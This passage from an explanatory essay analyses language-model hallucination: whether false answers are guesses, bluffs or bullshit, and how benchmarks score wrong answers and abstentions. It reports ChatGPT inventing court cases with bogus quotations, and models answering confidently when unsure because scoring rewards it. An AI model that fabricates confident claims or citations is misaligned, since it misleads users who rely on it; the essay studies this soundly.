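Calling the citation a guess implies that the model was trying to name the right case. It also makes what happened to the lawyer sound more innocent than it was, because people who guess in conversation normally say they are guessing. Alexander partly answers this objection by using the word "shameless", which implies that the guesser has ignored a rule other people follow.

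Unlike a guess, a bluff involves an intention to deceive. Poker players who bluff want their opponents to think they have a good hand, so critics who deny that models have intentions would object to the word. Kalai and colleagues use it more loosely, for a plausible answer that a student submits with little confidence, which does not require an intention to deceive. But a student who bluffs faces an examiner who knows the subject and has a good chance of noticing. The lawyer was less likely to notice a false answer, because he was using ChatGPT to find cases he didn't already know.

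A person who confabulates neither doubts the story nor means to deceive. A reader commenting on Alexander's essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, quoted the memory researchers Asaf Gilboa and Morris Moscovitch, who call confabulation "honest lying". The patient doesn't realise the story is false and may cling to it even when shown the truth. Alexander replied that an earlier draft had offered confabulation as a second explanation, citing Wernicke's, a brain disorder. He cut it because he couldn't see how training would encourage that kind of error.

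Researchers' evidence that models register uncertainty does not settle whether a false answer is a guess or a confabulation, though it seems to favour "guess". The same reader cited two brain-imaging studies, from 2001 and 2004, in which people's brains responded differently to true and false memories although the people endorsed both. An internal signal can therefore differ between true and false memories without the person being aware of it, and the same could be true of a model. Behaviour may be a better guide. GPT-4, unlike a patient who clings to a false memory, rejected most of its own false claims in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The comparison with confabulation works better for errors that a model repeats every time with no sign of doubt.

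The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, argues that liars misrepresent the facts or their own beliefs, while bullshitters misrepresent what they are trying to do. A politician who praises a town's people, for example, may not know or care whether the praise is true, as long as it sounds sincere.

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, who wrote the Scientific American article, apply this idea to ChatGPT. Fisher (2024) explains that they distinguish "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead people about the speaker's purpose, from "soft" bullshit, which only requires indifference to the truth. They count having no attitude to the truth as indifference, so ChatGPT produces soft bullshit even if it has no mind.

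Fisher objects that a thing without a mind may not be a speaker. Wind in the trees can make a "shhh" sound, but it isn't telling anyone to be quiet. Fisher therefore proposes a definition that doesn't depend on attitudes, under which a model bullshits if it responds to a factual question with a claim it has not first assessed for truth.

Under this definition, a model that estimates a 5% chance that a case exists and cites it anyway is guessing, because it has made some assessment. A model that cites a case without assessing whether it exists is bullshitting, even if the case turns out to be real.

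Fisher also holds that developers can prevent bullshitting. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond, and it wrote a detailed story. In November, the same prompt produced a reply that there was no record of such an incident. Fisher took this as a sign that ChatGPT had begun checking its answers for truth. Two conversations are weak evidence of that, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt without any change to the system.

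Butlin and Viebahn answer the charge of indifference differently. They argue that a model with only pretraining may have the function of producing probable text, but that the right further training can give it the function of producing true or informative sentences. A model need not care about truth to have this function, just as a heart has the function of pumping blood without caring about blood.

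If the description should depend on function, the best word for a false answer depends on how developers trained the model. "Guess" fits if the habit developed under an answer key, where only right answers earned a reward, while "bullshit" fits if it developed under human raters who could not check the facts and rewarded whatever sounded right. Commercial chatbots have had both kinds of training, so no single word is likely to fit all their errors. Routledge, in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, also argues for terms that identify specific problems with AI output, instead of one moral judgement on all of it.

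### Biographies, invented details and summaries

A multiple-choice guess is a single answer that is either right or wrong. Many replies to users are longer, so Kalai and colleagues' comparison with written exams suits them better.

Suppose a model is writing a biography. It can include 20 claims that are each 95% likely to be right, and it could add 10 more that are each 30% likely to be right. The table shows the average results, assuming the claims are independent.

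| | 20 claims | All 30 claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right claims | 19 | 22 |
| Wrong claims | 1 | 8 |
| Marks if errors lose nothing | 19 | 22 |
| Marks if each error loses 1 | 18 | 14 |
| Chance of no errors at all | 36% | About 2 in a million |

An examiner who gives a mark for each correct point and ignores errors encourages writers to add doubtful claims. One of Alexander's readers remembered that professors marked college essays roughly this way, so a well-organised paper with enough correct points usually passed.

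Leaving a doubtful claim out of an answer to a user is equivalent to leaving a multiple-choice question blank, but it is much easier because the writer doesn't have to admit ignorance and the rest of the answer is still useful. A lawyer who is given three real cases, for example, is no worse off without an invented fourth.

In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues describe bluffs as often specific, but the reader's classmates mixed their guesses with vague generalities and loosely related facts they knew. That is a sensible way to bluff an expert, because a vague sentence is hard to mark wrong. ChatGPT, by contrast, gave the lawyer specific cases that anyone could look up.

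Long answers also raise the question of how much error a reader should accept. Under Kalai and colleagues' theorem about pretraining, a text with one falsehood is an error, just like an entirely invented text. By that standard, even the careful 20-claim biography fails 64% of the time. Ordinary speakers tolerate more error. In another of Mandelkern and Dorst's examples, 98 people have accepted an invitation to a gala, and each is 99% likely to come. The chance that all of them come is only 37%, but "ninety-eight" still seems a good answer to someone who asks how many guests to expect. However, that answer will probably be nearly right, whereas one false claim about a crime in a biography could do serious harm.

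Invented supporting detail is harder to explain as a guess. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title and added a wrong year. DeepSeek also named Harvard, and Llama named MIT. On an exam that asked only for the title, the year could not earn a mark, and it would make the whole answer less likely to be true. If a title has a 5% chance of being right and a year independently has a 30% chance, both will be right only 1.5% of the time.

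A model asked for a dissertation's title may add a year and a university because sentences about dissertations in its pretraining data often include them. Raters who cannot check the facts might also prefer the fuller answer. An answer key that covers only the title would not reward the extra detail.

Supporting detail also makes a false answer less like a guess. Someone who guesses owes no reason, but a legal citation is itself a reason, which a lawyer gives a court to support a claim about the law. An invented citation is therefore a false answer to "How do you know?" A student who guesses the name of a case doesn't normally invent the text of the judgment too, but the judge in the 2023 case found that the bogus decisions contained bogus quotations and citations of their own.

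The John Major story has the same problem on a larger scale. ChatGPT described photographers capturing the scene, Major smiling as he climbed out of the pond, and the jokes he made about it in later interviews. The question was misleading because it asked about an event that apparently never happened. Exam candidates can usually assume that a question has an answer, and Kalai and colleagues' proof that guessing is the best policy under zero marking makes the same assumption. But chatbot users can ask about things that never happened, either by mistake or as a test.

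The comparison with exam guessing fits worst when a model wrongly summarises a document. In the blog post *Hallucination Scoring & Old AP Test Scoring*, Midwest Frontier AI finds the exam explanation otherwise plausible but objects that it does not seem to cover cases where a model has a source with the correct answer and still summarises it wrongly. The exam equivalent is a comprehension test with the passage printed on the paper. Students who get such questions wrong have usually misread or skimmed the passage. Leaving the answer blank would be strange, since they could read the passage again.

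Some wrong summaries could still be guesses. A model might lose track of one part of a long contract and fill the gap with a clause that contracts usually contain. If the clause changed each time someone asked for the summary, that would suggest a guess, while the same misreading every time would suggest a mistake.

A real case that does not support the argument may be more dangerous to the lawyer than an invented one. As Midwest Frontier AI notes, a reader who makes any effort to check will often spot a made-up reference. A real case may pass that check, and the lawyer would have to read it closely to find the problem.

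### A model that cannot tell users from examiners

Kalai and colleagues claim that models are always in test-taking mode, which suggests a defence of the comparison. A student can tell an exam from a conversation by the surroundings, but a model receives only text, and a question about someone's birthday may read the same whether it comes from a benchmark or from a friend planning a party. When the text is identical, the model assigns the same probabilities to its possible replies. If benchmarks have encouraged it to guess at such questions, it will also guess when users ask them.

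This is correct for identical prompts, but many real prompts contain clues. A request for precedents to use in a client's brief doesn't look much like a trivia question. Leading models also abstain more when a prompt states that errors lose marks, so the wording of a prompt can change how readily they answer. Whether they respond to subtler clues depends on whether training rewarded them for doing so.

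Nor does uncertainty about the setting make guessing the best policy. Suppose that a share e of a model's questions come from exams with zero marking, and the rest come from users, for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as losing L marks. A right answer is worth 1 mark in both settings and an abstention is worth 0. If the model has probability p of being right and cannot tell the settings apart, answering earns, on average,

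p − (1 − e)L(1 − p).

This is the formula for negative marking with a penalty of (1 − e)L instead of L. If half the questions come from exams and L is 9, the effective penalty is 4.5, and the model should answer when it is more than about 82% sure. If all the questions came from users, it would need to be 90% sure. If 99% came from exams, the effective penalty would be 0.09 and the threshold about 8%, so inventing a stranger's birthday, with a 0.27% chance of being right, would still lower the average score.

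A model that could not tell users from examiners would therefore have a reason to guess somewhat more than a careful adviser would, but not to invent birthdays or court cases. Inventing them would be worthwhile only if its training gave almost no weight to the harm that errors do to users. The defence explains how a habit of guessing could spread from exams to conversations, but it assumes that training produced the habit.

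The comparison has more force as a defence of the model against blame. If someone gave a lawyer a student's exam script and called it legal research, the fault would lie with that person, not the student. Williams and Bayne discuss a similar proposal by the philosopher Philip Nickel, who thinks that ultimate responsibility for a machine's speech lies with people or companies, or with nobody. Nickel compares the machine to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but the request is her father's. Williams and Bayne object that such cases normally have an obvious person in the father's position. It is hard to say who that would be for the invented citations, since OpenAI did not choose them and the lawyer had asked for real ones.

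## Should tests of AI models take marks off for errors?

If zero marking encourages language models to guess, one remedy is to deduct marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose doing this in the main benchmarks, keeping the same questions and stating the deduction in the prompt.

Taking marks off for errors is an old idea. Kalai and colleagues cite a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on how often a recognition program should reject an input rather than risk an error. Telling the model about the deduction is a newer idea.

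### Why the main benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues don't expect a separate hallucination test to help much, because a careful model would still score lower on most of the others. Their experiment with the two-answer safeguard allows a rough estimate of how many tests would have to change. On SimpleQA, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's score by 7 points under zero marking and raised it by 23 points with a penalty of 1. Suppose a leaderboard averages ten tests and the safeguard has the same effects on each. If only one test has the penalty, the safeguard lowers GPT-5's average by 4 points. At least three tests need the penalty before the safeguard raises the average. For Gemini 3 Pro, which lost 10 points under zero marking and gained 9 with the penalty, at least six tests would need it.

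The problem will not disappear as models learn more. Kalai and colleagues point out that some questions will always be unanswerable, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public. A test that takes no marks off for errors rewards guessing at those questions, however much a model knows about everything else.

### Deductions already in use

Some developers and testers already deduct marks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports test results with a "net score" that gives 1 mark for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, which puts the threshold for answering at 50% confidence. Kalai and colleagues think this is arguably better than giving wrong answers 0, though 50% isn't the right threshold for every use.

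Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, uses the same marks in a public benchmark. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A newer version has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. A language model grades each response as right, wrong, partial or not attempted. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so it runs from −100 to 100, and a model that attempts no questions scores 0.

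When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, Grok 4 had the highest accuracy and Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates. Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with a net score of 13. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of the 40 models tested scored above zero, which is the score a model would get by declining every question.

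Scores have risen a great deal since then. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results from before the mid-November 2026 model releases, Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. On accuracy alone, Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 68%.

The published scores imply that Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, while Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and 22% wrong. The table shows how the two models would compare under other penalties if their answers stayed the same.

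| Penalty for a wrong answer | Gemini 4 Carbon, marks per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1, marks per 100 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 0.54 | 56 | 56 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 9 | 18 | −130 |

With a penalty of 9 points per error, Gemini 4 Carbon would still score higher than a blank paper. None of the four leading models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did so on SimpleQA, even when told the scoring rule, although SimpleQA's questions were different from those Gemini 4 Carbon answered.

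### What the hallucination rate measures

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted)

The hallucination rate's denominator leaves out right answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not the share of its answers that are wrong. Claude Fable 5.1's scores imply a hallucination rate of about 69%, but only about a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong.

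A model can get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly every question. On the older set of questions, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* lists MiniCPM5-1B, a very small open model, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) reports that the model's net score was −1, the best for its size. Together, these figures imply that it answered no more than about 1% of the questions correctly.

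Its larger successor, MiniCPM5-2B, attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% of all questions right, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Its hallucination rate was 22%, although about 70% of the answers it gave were wrong.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of answers given | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 7% | 54 |
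| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 24% | 46 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 8% | 20% | 22% | About 70% | −12 |
| MiniCPM5-1B | At most 1% | About 1% | 1% | Over half | −1 |

The first two rows come from the newer questions and the last two from the older ones. Some of the figures are calculated from the others.

A low rate doesn't always mean that a model knows little. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the newer questions, at 4%. It was not among the top three on net score, so it must have got fewer than half of the questions right. But it still got far more right than either small model did.

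The opposite policy can also leave the net score unchanged. On the older questions, Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% and had a record accuracy of 67.2%, up from 65.4% for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5. But its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). For every 100 questions, the newer model gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the two models tie if each wrong answer loses one point. The newer model scores higher if errors aren't penalized, and the older one scores higher if the penalty is more than one point.

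Google's models, by contrast, now give fewer wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% when it led the benchmark in 2025, which implies that it got about 41% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 5% wrong on a harder set of questions. Kalai and colleagues hope new scoring will produce this kind of change, but nobody outside Google can tell whether the benchmark contributed to it.

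### One deduction among nine tests

The hallucination test AA-Omniscience counts towards Artificial Analysis' main ranking, the Intelligence Index. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that the company added it in version 4.0 and removed MMLU-Pro, one of the exams in Kalai and colleagues' survey that give wrong answers zero rather than taking marks off.

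The index scores accuracy and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) separately instead of using the net score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate a weight of 5%. A model that declined every question would therefore earn 5 of the 15 points available, the same as a model that answered every question and got half of them right.

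This formula also gives each model a different threshold for guessing. Let a be the share of questions that a model gets right and h its hallucination rate. Replacing one abstention with an answer that has probability p of being right raises the index if

p > 1/(3 − 2a − h).

The threshold is about 58% for Gemini 4 Carbon and would be 38% for a model with MiniCPM5-2B's results. For Claude Fable 5.1, it is about 100%, so even a certain answer would gain the model practically nothing. A right answer raises accuracy, but it also shrinks the denominator of the hallucination rate, so the model's existing errors count for more. Under the net score, the threshold is 50% for every model.

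Of the other eight tests in the index, at least five pass or fail each attempt. One of these is HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam. Models are asked to state their confidence, but the main score counts only right answers. In AA-Briefcase, which consists of realistic office projects, models have the option of abandoning a task as impossible, but the instructions include "Do not use it to escape difficulty."

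Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs outside the index, penalizes false statements more heavily. If a model's documents contain one serious hallucination, the whole task scores zero. But an abandoned task also scores zero, so submitting doubtful work never scores worse than giving up. The rule does favor leaving out doubtful details that the marking criteria don't require. The check covers only claims about the facts of the case and the documents supplied with the task, not citations to case law. It would therefore not catch invented cases like those ChatGPT gave the lawyer in 2023.

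None of these scoring rules fully implements Kalai and colleagues' proposal for open rubrics, which would vary the penalty for errors and tell the model what it is each time. AA-Omniscience always deducts the same amount for an error, so it can't measure whether a model becomes more careful when the penalty rises.

### A penalty of four marks

Deductions can also change the ranking of finished products. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial retrieval-augmented generation systems, which search a collection of documents and give the relevant passages to a language model. Each system was run three times on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, with one document collected for each question. A wrong answer lost 4 marks, which puts the threshold at 80%. The systems were not told about the penalty, so the scores reflect how they normally behave.

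For 18 of the questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer. The researchers kept these as "canaries". A system that is supposed to rely on its documents should decline to answer these questions, so any answer, even a correct one, lost 4 marks.

| System | Right | Declined | Average marks per question | Canaries answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 0.86 | 22% |
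| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 0.79 | 98% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 0.77 | 17% |
| Model without documents | 28.6% | 16.0% | −1.93 | Exempt |

Gemini had the highest accuracy, but OpenAI's system scored higher once errors lost marks. OpenAI's system stayed in first place at every penalty from 1 to 9, according to do Rosario and colleagues.

That result depends partly on the canaries. Gemini answered 53 of its 54 canary attempts and got 33 right, but under the special rule each of those right answers lost 4 marks. Under ordinary negative marking, OpenAI's lead at a penalty of 4 would shrink by about two-thirds, and at a penalty of 1 Gemini would be ahead. Penalising a true answer makes sense for a company that wants only what its own documents support, but less sense for someone who just wants the right answer.

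Even without the special rule, Gemini's 33 right and 20 wrong answers to the canaries would have scored −47 at a penalty of 4 marks per wrong answer, so it would have done better to decline every canary. At a penalty of 1 mark, the same answers would have scored 13.

All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which came third. They found after the test that OpenAI's and Gemini's systems, but not their own, had been told to decline when the documents lacked an answer, so CustomGPT.ai's system was cautious without that instruction. Having the documents affected the results much more than scoring did, cutting wrong answers from about 56% to between 2% and 3%.

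### Choosing the penalty

No single penalty suits every use, because errors differ in how much harm they do. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an elevator's capacity limit, where a false answer could be dangerous, whereas inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does little harm. Errors about the same fact can also be more or less serious, since overstating the elevator's capacity is worse than understating it.

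Kalai and colleagues propose testing models at several stated penalties. Stating in the prompt that an error loses 3 marks settles how cautious the model should be on that question. Someone choosing a model for legal research could look at its results under a high penalty, and someone who wants quiz ideas could look at those under a low one.

A leaderboard still needs a main score, and someone has to choose the penalty for errors. Giving wrong answers zero marks is also a choice of penalty, and a penalty of zero is too low for almost any use in which people act on the answers. Sometimes its exact size doesn't affect the ranking. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon beats Claude Fable 5.1 at any penalty above about half a mark. The exact penalty matters more for closely matched models such as Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

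Large penalties magnify mistakes in the marking. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 5% of questions, and a model gives the true answer to every question. It scores 95 out of 100 under zero marking but only 50 with a penalty of 9. If an abstention is mistaken for a wrong answer, the score doesn't change under zero marking, but the model loses the full penalty under negative marking. In trial runs, do Rosario and colleagues found that the program for identifying abstentions was failing without warning, and that its fallback would have counted every abstention as an error. They fixed it before the main test.

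### Users who state no threshold

People don't usually tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering a question. Kalai and colleagues concede this and say closed rubrics have the advantage of resembling real use.

Open rubrics have another problem besides realism. A model that always guesses unless the prompt mentions a penalty, and then follows the rule perfectly, would get excellent marks on every open rubric but still invent birthdays for ordinary users. A second model that follows stated rules equally well, but is also careful when nobody mentions marks, would get the same scores, so open rubrics alone give a developer no reason to prefer it.

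Test developers could detect the difference by also deducting marks without announcing the penalty, as Do Rosario and colleagues did. Kalai and colleagues see some value in this approach too, because a model would have to work out for itself how serious an error would be, but they add that different harms are hard to assess. The developers would have to decide how many marks to take off for a wrong elevator limit, and a model could reasonably arrive at a different figure.

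Open rubrics are more useful where someone other than the user can state the threshold. For example, a company that builds a legal research tool could give the model a standing instruction to answer only when it is at least 95% sure. But that would help only if the model followed the threshold, and most of the small models that Moon tested hardly responded to one.

### Products that often decline

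A developer whose model does well on a test that penalizes errors might still lose customers. Users notice immediately when a chatbot declines to answer, but they may not discover a false answer until much later, if at all. A company that tracks how often users return could therefore conclude that they prefer guesses.

The retrieval study shows that excessive caution is a problem. CustomGPT.ai's system declined about one in ten of the questions whose answers were in its documents. In earlier trial runs, a third of its failures were abstentions on questions whose answers the search had found. But a system can be careful without declining so often. OpenAI's system declined only about 2% of the answerable questions, and it answered only 12 of its 54 canary attempts.

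Users lose more answers when a model has no documents to search. Gemini 4 Carbon declined or only partly answered about 37% of the AA-Omniscience questions. These questions are deliberately difficult, so users would presumably see far fewer refusals in everyday conversation.

There is some evidence that hallucinations affect which product professionals choose. Harvey, the legal AI company behind LAB-AA, found that hallucinations were a primary factor when experts chose between two otherwise comprehensive responses. But both responses attempted the task, so this doesn't show whether the experts would prefer no answer to a doubtful one.

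If customers do prefer confident answers, changing the tests won't remove that preference, but it would stop leaderboards from adding to it. Claude Opus 5's results suggest that a small deduction for errors may not be enough to do that. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that the model took first place in the Intelligence Index while its hallucination rate climbed to 50% because it answered more often when unsure.

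### Caution and knowledge

As with students, two models with the same knowledge can score differently under a penalty because one is more cautious.

The objection that taking marks off for errors puts risk-averse test-takers at a disadvantage is weaker for models than for students. Denying a student a university place because of an aversion to risk is unfair, but nobody owes a model a fair chance at the top of a leaderboard. A model's caution also affects the people who use it, so they have good reason to want it measured. Developers can also change how cautious a model is, while an exam board can't do that for a candidate.

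Accuracy scores that don't penalize errors reflect a model's willingness to guess as well as its knowledge. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on SimpleQA understated what it could answer until the prompt told it to guess. Stating in the prompt that errors carry no penalty gives a better measure of knowledge, because every model then has the same instruction to answer. Scores at higher stated penalties can then show how well each model decides when not to answer.

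Those two results need to appear together. MiniCPM5-2B had a net score of −12, while Qwen3.5 9B, a larger open model, scored −53 despite getting twice as many questions right. A reader who saw only the net scores might think the smaller model knew more.

### Hedged answers

Careful people often give an answer but admit they are unsure, as in "I think it was 1912, but check." If the right year is 1913, a marking scheme with only three categories (right, wrong and abstained) has to count this as either wrong or an abstention. Marking it wrong treats the speaker like someone who stated 1912 as fact, while marking it as an abstention ignores the wrong date. If the right year is 1912, the warning adds no marks.

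Kalai and colleagues accept that their three categories are deliberately simple and would like benchmarks to handle phrases such as "I would guess". The partial category in AA-Omniscience doesn't solve this, because an incomplete answer isn't necessarily uncertain, or vice versa.

A benchmark could instead ask for a probability with each answer and apply the Brier penalty that Damani and colleagues used in training. A wrong answer given with 30% confidence would lose 0.09 marks, and one given with full confidence would lose 1. A model couldn't avoid losing marks by giving every answer a low probability, because a right answer given with 30% confidence would earn only 0.51. HLE-Diamond already collects the confidence scores this would require.

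Users mostly read words rather than percentages, so a test would also have to check that the model's wording matched its confidence. "I'm fairly sure" might mean 60% to one reader and 90% to another. A grader would have to decide how a typical user would interpret the phrase, which is harder than checking a date against an answer key.
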